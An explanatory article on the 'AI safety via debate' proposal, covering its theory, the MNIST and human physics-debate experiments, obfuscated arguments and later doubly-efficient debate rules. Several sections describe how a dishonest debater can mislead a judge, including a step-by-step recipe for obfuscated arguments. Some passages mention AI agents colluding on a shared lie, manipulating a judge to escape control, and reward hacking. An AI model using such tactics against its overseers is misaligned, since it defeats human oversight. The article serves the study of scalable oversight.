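"AI safety via debate" also expresses three hopes that do not follow from the claim alone. The first is that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting agents will be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures, because otherwise developers might not use debate at all.

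### One line of argument instead of the whole tree

Suppose the judge asks two AI agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it thinks another statement wouldn't change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and of Alaska after Alice's reply.

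A full discussion would cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and many other destinations. If the agents had ten sensible things to say at each of six turns, there would be a million possible debates. The judge reads only one of them, but it is good evidence about the rest if both agents play well. Bob could have attacked any part of Alice's answer and chose the attack he thought strongest, so if it fails, his other attacks would probably have failed too.

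Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every way the game could continue, so novices can't evaluate it. But they can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

For this to work, the agents have to stick to their answers. If Alice responds to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bob has already named somewhere better than Alaska. The aim is to train agents to give the best answer first, so she should lose even though we would welcome her change of mind in an ordinary conversation. If Bali really is the best choice and the passport can arrive in time, two perfect players would both say Bali.

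An agent also loses if its opponent refutes even one of its points. This differs from competitive debating between people, where debaters lose points for leaving an argument unanswered. A judge may find the rule hard to apply when Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows only that the weak one is misleading. The rule also suits a chain of reasoning better than a case built from many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. For such cases, "AI safety via debate" suggests that agents state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the agent overstated its confidence, but it calls for experiments before relying on this approach.

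### Debating in training and answering afterwards

The agents would learn by self-play, as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. One network can argue both sides, which keeps them evenly matched. Training would take more debates than people could judge, so Irving and colleagues planned to have people judge only some of the debates and to train a reward model on those verdicts, as in the 2017 experiment.

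Debate uses many of the same components as RLHF, but the judge hears the case against each answer before choosing. The reward model can be less capable than the agents as long as judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Irving was not certain that it would be. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, he said that if a judge needed human-level ability, developers would have to align the judge before using it to align anything else.

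Once training is over, a user can stop the game after step 2 and take the agent's answer. The agent has learned to open with answers it can defend, so it should give the same answer whether or not a debate follows. Irving also described more careful approaches. The system could simulate a thousand debates about the question and report which answer usually wins. For an important question, people could judge a few of the debates themselves and also learn the reasons for the answer.

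The same game can handle answers too long for anyone to check. Irving's example was a 300-page book with a malicious argument hidden in the middle. Each agent writes a book as its opening answer, and the two then debate which is better. An opponent who finds the bad passage can win by showing the judge that passage alone, so the best strategy is to write a book without one. The agents must be unable to misquote the books, or the judge would have no solid fact on which to end the debate.

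### What each round of debate adds

The mathematical argument for debate replaces the human judge with a fast computer program. Its running time must be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as n² for a question n symbols long. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. The argument assumes that the two debaters have unlimited computing power.

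Sudoku on a very large grid shows what the judge gains from each statement. With no debaters, the judge can check whether a completed grid obeys the rules, but may have no fast way to tell whether an unfinished one can be completed. If Alice can make one statement, she can write down a solution for the judge to check. If Bob can then reply, the judge can settle a harder question, such as whether there is a legal way to fill in a few squares that makes the puzzle impossible to finish. Alice fills in the squares, Bob tries to finish the puzzle, and the judge checks Bob's grid. Alice is right if she can fill in the squares so that no reply from Bob completes the puzzle.

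In the table, q is the question; x, y and z are statements; and H is the judge's yes-or-no decision. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements in the debate | What the judge can settle | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P, which a fast program can solve |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP, where a fast program can check a proposed solution |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
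| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. Debates of the kind in the last row belong to it because a computer could work out the winner by going through every possible debate, storing only the current one and a few notes on each turn, though this could take longer than the age of the universe. It is also a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be turned into a debate of this kind.

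Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer, provided both sides play optimally. They compare learning from demonstrations to P and RLHF to NP, because in RLHF the judge has to recognise a good answer when shown one. Debate would then let the same judge supervise work far beyond what it could check alone.

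Mathematicians have not proved that solving a problem is harder than checking a solution (the P versus NP question). Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that hundreds of AI-written proofs released in October 2026 brought an answer no closer. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November, AI systems proved an algebraic version of the P ≠ NP conjecture, long considered a warm-up for the original.

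The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. People and neural networks don't meet these conditions, and the paper calls its complexity arguments "analogies only". Irving, Christiano and Amodei took the theorem to show that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit how capable the supervised system can be. They did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

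The assumption of unlimited computing power matters because an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed this out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and designed protocols that avoid the problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that the judge need not read the whole debate. One debater writes out every step of the check that the judge would have made, the other points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If the full check would take a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge can decide after reading 23 bits.

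### Counting primes when the judge can check only one number

One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers below a given limit. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test every number below the limit.

For example, Alice might claim that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). If Bob disputes this, Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to seven. The true figures add up to six, so at least one of hers must be false. Bob names a half with a false figure, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

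| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice splits her claim | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

After four challenges, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the false count in a different half, but she would still have ended up making a false claim about a single number. If she had said six at the start, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob could not have won.

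Each doubling of the range adds only one challenge. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, Bob needs 100 challenges, while testing every number would take about 10³⁰ checks. The best counting method known to the authors needed around 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

The judge has little work to do because the debaters do the rest. Alice has to know the count for every range that comes up, and Bob has to know which of her figures is false, not just that the total is wrong. Later debates between people ran into obfuscated arguments, where both sides could know that a long argument was wrong somewhere but neither could find the faulty step.

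### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018, language models could not hold a useful debate, so the researchers used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters needed an advantage over the judge, so both saw the whole digit, while the judge saw only the pixels the debaters chose to reveal.

The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from either four or six pixels chosen at random from the pen stroke. Its training ended before the debates began. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels from the stroke, and the winner was the debater whose digit then got the higher score from the judge.

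In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded. In a harder version, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar commits to a digit | Honest debater wins, liar does not commit |
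|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When the liar committed in advance, the judge was right far more often than with random pixels, even though the liar chose half of them. The judge had only two digits to choose from in each game, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because the honest debater had to win against each of the nine possible lies. An image of a 5 presumably contains more pixels that suggest a 5 than pixels that suggest a 6. Knowing the lie also helped the honest debater, who could choose pixels to rule out that digit. When the liar did not commit, the honest debater's two or three pixels had to rule out nine digits at once, and the liar could wait to see which digit was still plausible.

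The order of play mattered much more without commitment. With four pixels, the honest debater won 68.4 percent of the time when moving second and 51.0 percent when moving first. With commitment, the gap was three percentage points. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) prove for a simplified model of this game that a large advantage for the last speaker is a warning sign, because it means the outcome depends on more than the truth.

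Most successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. A dishonest debater could easily convince the judge that a 5 was an 8, for example, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the stroke. An honest debater could have refuted this claim by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules did not allow it.

The experiment left most of the proposal untested. The debaters were untrained search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so. The results therefore don't show whether training would produce honest debaters. The judge had too little information but none of a person's prejudices. Each statement was a real pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) found the results promising but asked whether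 the central claim would hold where statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters much better than themselves at persuasion and deception.

Kovařík and Carey also found questions on which revealing facts one at a time fails badly. Suppose a statement is true only if seven pixels are all white, and each debater may reveal three pixels. The honest debater can show only three of the seven, while the liar reveals irrelevant pixels. If the judge thinks each of the other four is as likely to be black as white, the judge gives the statement a probability of 1 in 16, even when it is true. They noted that debaters who can use language can avoid this problem by making a broad claim and being held to it.

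The OpenAI team had tried a debate like this informally. Two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a third, who couldn't see it. They could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. In the paper's example, Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob, who is lying, says it's a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Bob has to invent more and more details, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player tended to win, and that they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask questions to give the liar a chance.

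### Amplification, from which debate came

Irving arrived at debate while trying to understand Christiano's amplification, which answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Few people could judge this well at a glance, and waiting to see how each design turned out would take years. But a person can ask which design would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong. Copies of an AI system answer these questions, the person combines the answers, and the system learns to give the combined answer directly. The slightly improved system can then help the person with slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

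They tested the training process on five artificial tasks. One amounts to tracking a card through dozens of repeats of the same shuffle. To find where the card is after 32 shuffles, you can ask where it is after 16, and then where a card in that position goes after 16 more. The system first gave random answers, then learned to follow two or three shuffles and used that ability to learn longer sequences. Without ever seeing the correct answers, it learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on those answers.

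A short hand-written program replaced the person, so the experiment showed that this kind of training can be stable but not that people can split up real questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) lists that ability as an assumption, along with the ability to do very small pieces of the work. In its example of defending a computer network, a person might ask about attacks on the servers, on the routers, and on both together. If they forgot to ask about combined attacks, they could get a reassuring but wrong answer.

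Irving told the Future of Life Institute how he got from amplification to debate. He had been thinking about training one system to answer questions, another to explain the answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on, which seemed absurdly complicated. Then AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, showed how well machine learning could do at a game with one winner and one loser. He realised that if each explainer had to find flaws in the previous statement, the arrangement would become such a game.

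Amplification and debate correspond closely, as counting primes shows. To count the primes below 16 with amplification, a person would split the range in half, ask for the count in each half, and add the answers. Repeating this down to single numbers gives a tree of 31 questions, and an error in any answer can make the total wrong. In a debate, Bob picks the false answer at each level, so the players visit only five of the 31 questions. If the strongest possible opponent cannot find a false answer along any branch, the whole tree is correct. In complexity theory, both methods reach PSPACE, which can be defined either by long games between two players or by repeatedly splitting a problem into parts.

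Debate gives the person more help than amplification does. In Irving's example, people assessing a job application are unknowingly biased by the applicant's name. With amplification, they have to think to ask whether the name affected them, whereas in a debate an opponent can bring it up. Debates can also be shorter. If a person can only compare destinations two at a time, amplification needs about ten levels of questions to find the best of a thousand destinations, but in a debate Bob can just name a better one than Alice chose.

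The shortcut depends on Bob being good enough to find the right reply. Suppose Alice says there are no black swans, but exactly one exists. Bob has to find it, and if he can't, Alice wins with a false answer. Irving thought this might be amplification's biggest advantage over debate.

### What the authors worried about

The paper has a long section on why debate might fail, including its cost. Agents that must learn to argue may need larger networks and more computation than agents that only answer, and they also need human judges. If debate produces weaker systems for the same money, developers may choose a cheaper, less safe method. Irving and colleagues hoped that looking for objections to one's own answer is a good way to think, in which case practice at debating might make the agents more capable.

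Self-play had worked very well for Go, but no theory guaranteed that it would lead debating agents to the equilibrium in which both are honest. "AI safety via debate" described how training could cycle instead. Both agents learn to be honest, and since neither hears lies anymore, they gradually forget how to refute them. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. In other games, training against opponents saved from earlier stages only sometimes prevents such cycles. Real agents would also only approximate the equilibrium, and the paper offered no solid argument that they would then be close to honest.

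Chance causes a different problem. Suppose the question is how a 20-step plan will typically turn out, and each step is as likely to go well as badly. Alice describes a future in which all 20 go well. Bob cannot call any single step implausible, but the whole story has a probability of about one in a million. In this case he could point out that 20 successes in a row are suspicious. "AI safety via debate" expresses doubt that such a sign always exists, and leaves the problem open. The 2023 protocols were designed partly to deal with it.

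Even simple statistics are awkward to debate. The agents would have to halve the world's population about 33 times to settle the average height of everyone on Earth by the method used for primes. Irving later suggested picking one person at random and penalising each agent by the square of its error, so that each agent does best by giving the true average. He admitted that he had no similar remedy for a forecaster who has studied years of weather and predicts rain by intuition.

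Irving and colleagues also conceded that training a very capable AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They considered rewarding both agents when both were honest, but unless the developers could recognise honesty, the agents could earn the reward by agreeing on the same lie. They therefore kept the contest, and pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning can already produce agents that fool their reward functions, as in the boat race.

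A sufficiently capable agent might manipulate the judge into doing something harmful. Short statements should make this harder, because the opponent can warn the judge before the manipulation is complete. This works only if the opponent notices the attempt and the judge listens. The paper also acknowledges that a single successful manipulation could be enough if it frees a misaligned system from control.

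Honest debates may also be too hard to follow. The paper gives the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One agent, Alice, says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The agents narrow the dispute down to one small inference, which the judge might be able to check from its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. The authors expected this to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether an agent could slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. In a debate of 100 statements, a person might also check each step but lose track of the whole. The authors thought it acceptable for such debates to end with an honest admission of ignorance, but warned that "successful lies could be disastrous".

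Finally, judges may believe whatever they want to believe. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may have to rely on facts that both agents know but the judge rejects. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to judge an argument by one's existing beliefs rather than its logic. The theorem suggests that above some level of competence, a judge's limits stop mattering much, but nobody knew whether people reach that level. "AI safety via debate" suggested majority votes, better instructions, practice, and choosing judges who do well on tests of reasoning. If these weren't enough, developers could restrict debate to questions that people judge well, provided they could identify those questions.

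In 2019 Irving called human flaws the most important reason for concern about debate. Language models were still too weak to debate, so he proposed starting with people in all three roles, with experts arguing before a judge who knew less.

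## Debates between people and the problem of obfuscated arguments

Researchers used people in all three roles partly out of necessity, as Askell, a philosopher working on debate at OpenAI, explained in a talk in London in 2018. However, the lack of AI debaters hardly mattered for one of the open questions, whether a person can tell which of two well-informed debaters is lying. To test this, the judge has to be a person, but the debaters only have to know more than the judge does.

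### The case for social scientists

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but changes their mind when somebody points out the bias, debate should give fairer answers than the judge would reach alone. But if the judge likes having the bias confirmed, training will produce debaters who confirm it. Irving and Askell did not know which kind of judge most people would be. They thought machine learning researchers were poorly trained to find out, and called for psychologists, economists and other social scientists to run the experiments.

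Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges," modeled on Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years, and a short training course improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or more.

A useful experiment needs a question whose answer the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, a plausible false answer, and some facts that the judge can check. It also needs good liars, who are harder to find. Safety depends on how judges do against the best possible liar, but experts have mostly practised telling the truth. People also reveal that they are lying. In the game with the photograph of a cat or dog, a judge could ask both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible, and only the honest player would manage it fluently. An AI system might invent details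 just as fluently, so the honest player's win would be weak evidence that debate is safe with AI systems. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error, where an experiment makes an unsafe method look safe.

OpenAI staff also tried a few debates on theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson watching believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised this. In the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several people who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. Two informal debates are very little evidence about human judges, but they suggested that the rules could determine who won.

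### Physics puzzles before a lay judge

Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang worked on the rules for debate at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson, which rewards lazy or wrong answers. If the researchers could find rules that rewarded human experts for honesty, they could use similar rules to train machines.

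Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted questions that the debaters understood thoroughly but that still confused intelligent judges. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos clearly showed what happened, but no one on the team could explain why.

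One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a worse one. At first, they took turns writing up to 350 characters of whatever they liked, and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website judged the transcripts. These workers tended to rush, but the debates still did not work reliably with very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

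The team had planned to measure whether judges were more accurate after a debate than after reading a single explanation. Instead, they set a target of more than 90 percent correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes for the judge to read and decide. They then debated mostly among themselves, looked for tricks that let the dishonest debater win, and changed the rules to stop those tricks. This found problems quickly, but it did not measure how often the honest debater won.

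### The liars' tricks and the new rules

The liar's simplest trick was to evade questions. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had uneven density, the liar pretended not to understand and asked an unrelated question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the liar could keep returning to the most persuasive part of their case.

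The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters write a short argument of two to four claims at the same time, and then each objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, so the dishonest debater can no longer go back to a stronger point. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

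Somebody has to choose which objection to pursue. A judge who knows no physics can only guess, but the debaters should have a better idea of which one matters. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Barnes explained the solution, which was to let a debater choose but deduct a small part of that debater's score each time. If an honest debater knows where the mistake is, losing a few points to reach it is worthwhile, because exposing it wins the debate. A dishonest debater can also give up points to steer the debate, but will never find a mistake in a sound argument. The deduction also stopped dishonest debaters from forcing a draw by repeating the same question.

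Liars could also mislead the judge with true statements, by breaking a problem down so that every claim was correct but the claims together suggested the wrong answer. The honest debater then had no false claim to attack. The remedy was to add a question to each round, asking which answer was better given everything the debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could choose to argue about that question and explain why the true claims didn't support the conclusion.

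Shifting definitions were harder to deal with. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. The liar used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain this to a confused judge.

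The team responded with cross-examination. With AI debaters, the system would save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't pick whichever meaning helps its side. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the term also includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

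People can't be copied, so the team used substitutes for copying. In one version, the debaters went back to an earlier point and replayed the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is larger.

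The team also changed the scoring to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 percent while the liar says 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. The team replaced this with a rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily enough that debaters get the best average score by stating their real confidence.

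By August 2020, the team was ready to have outsiders look for flaws in its debate rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest debaters. OpenAI offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. To qualify as judges, Mechanical Turk workers had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly but get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The judges had five minutes to decide the final round.

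### A hundred steps and one mistake

Barnes had already run into a different problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it must, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue the opposite using the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and every step looked plausible. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

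In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that liars seemed able to construct arguments like this for every physics question the team had been studying. They called these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong. But there are too many steps to check them all, and neither debater knows where the mistake is.

Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows that her conclusion is false but doesn't know which step is wrong. If he picks one at random for the judge to examine, he has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the mistake. Otherwise, the judge sees him challenge a correct step. Narrowing the argument down by halves, as in the prime-counting debate, doesn't help, because Bob would have to guess correctly about seven times in a row which half contains the mistake.

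If Alice's argument is sound and Bob is lying, he can still say that it must contain a mistake he can't find. The judge again checks a step and finds nothing wrong. The next table shows how little the judge learns from random checks, assuming the judge thought before the debate that a sound argument and one with a single mistake were equally likely.

| Steps checked out of 100 | Chance of finding a single mistake | Judge's confidence that the argument is sound, if no mistake turns up |
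|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 90.9% |

To become reasonably sure, the judge has to check nearly every step, which is what debate was supposed to avoid. No simple rule for the judge helps. If the judge accepts any argument unless Bob can show a mistake in it, Alice can argue for a false conclusion and win 99 percent of the time. If the judge rejects any long argument that Bob says is wrong somewhere, Bob can defeat every true conclusion that needs a long argument.

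Making an obfuscated argument does not require Alice to know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that she thinks is about 50 percent likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is wrong, and nobody knows which. Alice can split each of them in the same way, using new statements she is unsure about. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. For a physics question, she would instead choose claims that sound like an honest debater's.

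### When refuting a lie is harder than telling it

Obfuscated arguments can make lying easier than refuting a lie, the opposite of what Irving and colleagues claimed in 2018. A dishonest debater only has to put together some plausible claims, while the opponent may need more computing power than anyone has to find the false one. In Irving and colleagues' example of a proof thousands of pages long, the honest debater, Alice, names the exact lemma where the first mistake occurs. If she had known only that the theorem was false, the debate could not have narrowed to a small step for the judge to check.

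This difficulty does not arise in the theorem about PSPACE, which assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody had found its factors. A liar can claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell the two sides' arguments apart.

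Irving and others had known for years that perfect play might take too much computation. The new observation was that people could create this problem deliberately, in ordinary language, in ways that looked much like honest play. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random checks. Irving and colleagues had compared RLHF to NP, so in theory debate loses most of its advantage over RLHF. Debate might still verify arguments too long for a person to check unaided, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

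Amplification is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Suppose a person splits a question into 100 smaller ones, and the AI system gives a plausible but wrong answer to one of them because it does not know the right answer. The person combines the answers correctly and gets a false result. Someone would have to go through the whole tree of questions to tell this from a sound result. In debate, Bob was supposed to lead the judge to the wrong answer without searching the tree, but he can't do that here.

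The experimental evidence for the problem is weaker than the theory. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that liars can do this. They had written several such arguments and judged by eye that people could, with practice, produce them in general. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. Still, Barnes thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, was less sure that it would matter in practice. In a newsletter, *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, Shah (2021) suggested that techniques for making AI systems robust might also help here, but wanted to see more work on the question.

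### Why the obvious remedies fell short

A judge can't safely dismiss every long argument in which each step has to be right, because honest arguments can also take that form. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, and one had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written. For the smallest claims, the two debaters' stated probabilities differed by at most four percentage points. The scoring rule could favour the honest debater only if the judge was often at least 99 percent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

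Looking for arguments that don't match a debater's real reasons for an answer would also not reliably expose dishonesty, because honest arguments can have the same mismatch. For example, an expert may know the answer from experience and then have to build a long explanation for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts could justifiably be 90 percent confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

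A reader suggested letting Bob start a second debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had considered this, but Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. He might say that, in his experience of solving physics problems, arguments about energy are usually cleaner than arguments about forces. Another physicist might agree, but the judge couldn't check this. In the debate about the pipes, Bob could instead have pointed to the impossibility of perpetual motion and asked the judge to weigh that against Alice's argument. This might have worked, but the judge would have had to compare two large arguments in an unfamiliar field, and debate was meant to make that unnecessary.

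If both sides write out their complete arguments, a model trained to imitate a human judge can check every step. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, and it leaves little need for a debate. Checking random steps is also enough if an argument can fail only when many of its steps are wrong. If a false conclusion needed at least 20 bad steps out of 100, checking ten at random would expose at least one about 90 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano doubted that arguments this short or this robust could justify many important decisions.

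They also looked for another way to supervise what a model has learned from experience. In imitative generalization, a model would search for written guidance that helps people judge known examples correctly and that people also find reasonable in itself. Barnes gave the example of labelling dog breeds from photographs. If every husky in the examples stands on snow, a neural network may learn to label any dog on snow a husky. People would reject that rule and prefer one about pointed ears and thick fur, even if both fitted the examples equally well. But Barnes said that they did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work. The guidance would have to hold as much knowledge as a large neural network and still be understandable to people.

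The other possibility was to restrict debate to a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find mistakes. Barnes and Christiano could not describe such a class in 2020, and later work on prover-estimator debate tried to do so.

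## Debate rules designed to defeat obfuscated arguments

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Irving, published debate rules for arguments in which the honest debater can check every step. These rules did not help with the physics debates, where nobody could find the mistake. In 2025, the same three researchers published different rules that let an honest debater beat a bad argument without finding its mistake.

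### Why the 2018 theorem needed unlimited computing power

The 2018 theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, and nobody knows a fast way to solve the hardest of these. If a debate has 50 statements, with two sensible options for each, there are about 10¹⁵ possible debates. An honest debater may have to search a large share of them to be sure of choosing a winning statement, while a liar who only wants to sound plausible can skip the search. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an honest neural network will beat a dishonest one of the same size.

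Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered only questions that a procedure of T steps can settle, where T may be large but grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Their rules must let the honest debater win with about T log T steps of work, little more than the procedure itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They called this doubly-efficient debate because the rules limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

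### Human judgement as a question with a price

One of their examples is a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company or a government millions of dollars, so every passage has to be correct, and correctness is a matter of human judgement. Having experts read a whole contract to produce a single training label would be far too expensive.

The mathematical model represents human judgement as an oracle, which answers any yes-or-no question in one step without showing how. The debaters can consult it freely, which represents language models predicting what a person would say. The judge's questions go to real people, so the rules must allow only a few.

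The closed box is also the reason for having two debaters. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. But that method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for a person's opinion of a contract. When a computation can consult an oracle, the general theorem behind the method no longer holds. Competition between two debaters gets round this, and the simplest rules are short:

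1. Alice writes out the whole procedure, including the answer she predicts a person would give wherever it calls for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

Bob can redo all T steps himself, so he can find the wrong step if Alice lies, and he has none to point to if she is honest. A procedure of a million steps still needs only one human judgement. Alice can't obfuscate, because she has to break her argument into steps that Bob can check.

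### Noisy judges and lucky stories

People don't always give the same answer, so the full version of the rules uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says there is a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

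Under the 2018 rules, Alice could get away with a story in which all 20 steps of a risky plan went well. Under the 2023 rules, she states only the probability that each step goes well, say 0.5. She and Bob then each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is no higher than Alice's stated probability, the step goes well. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random, so a liar can't arrange 20 successes in a row.

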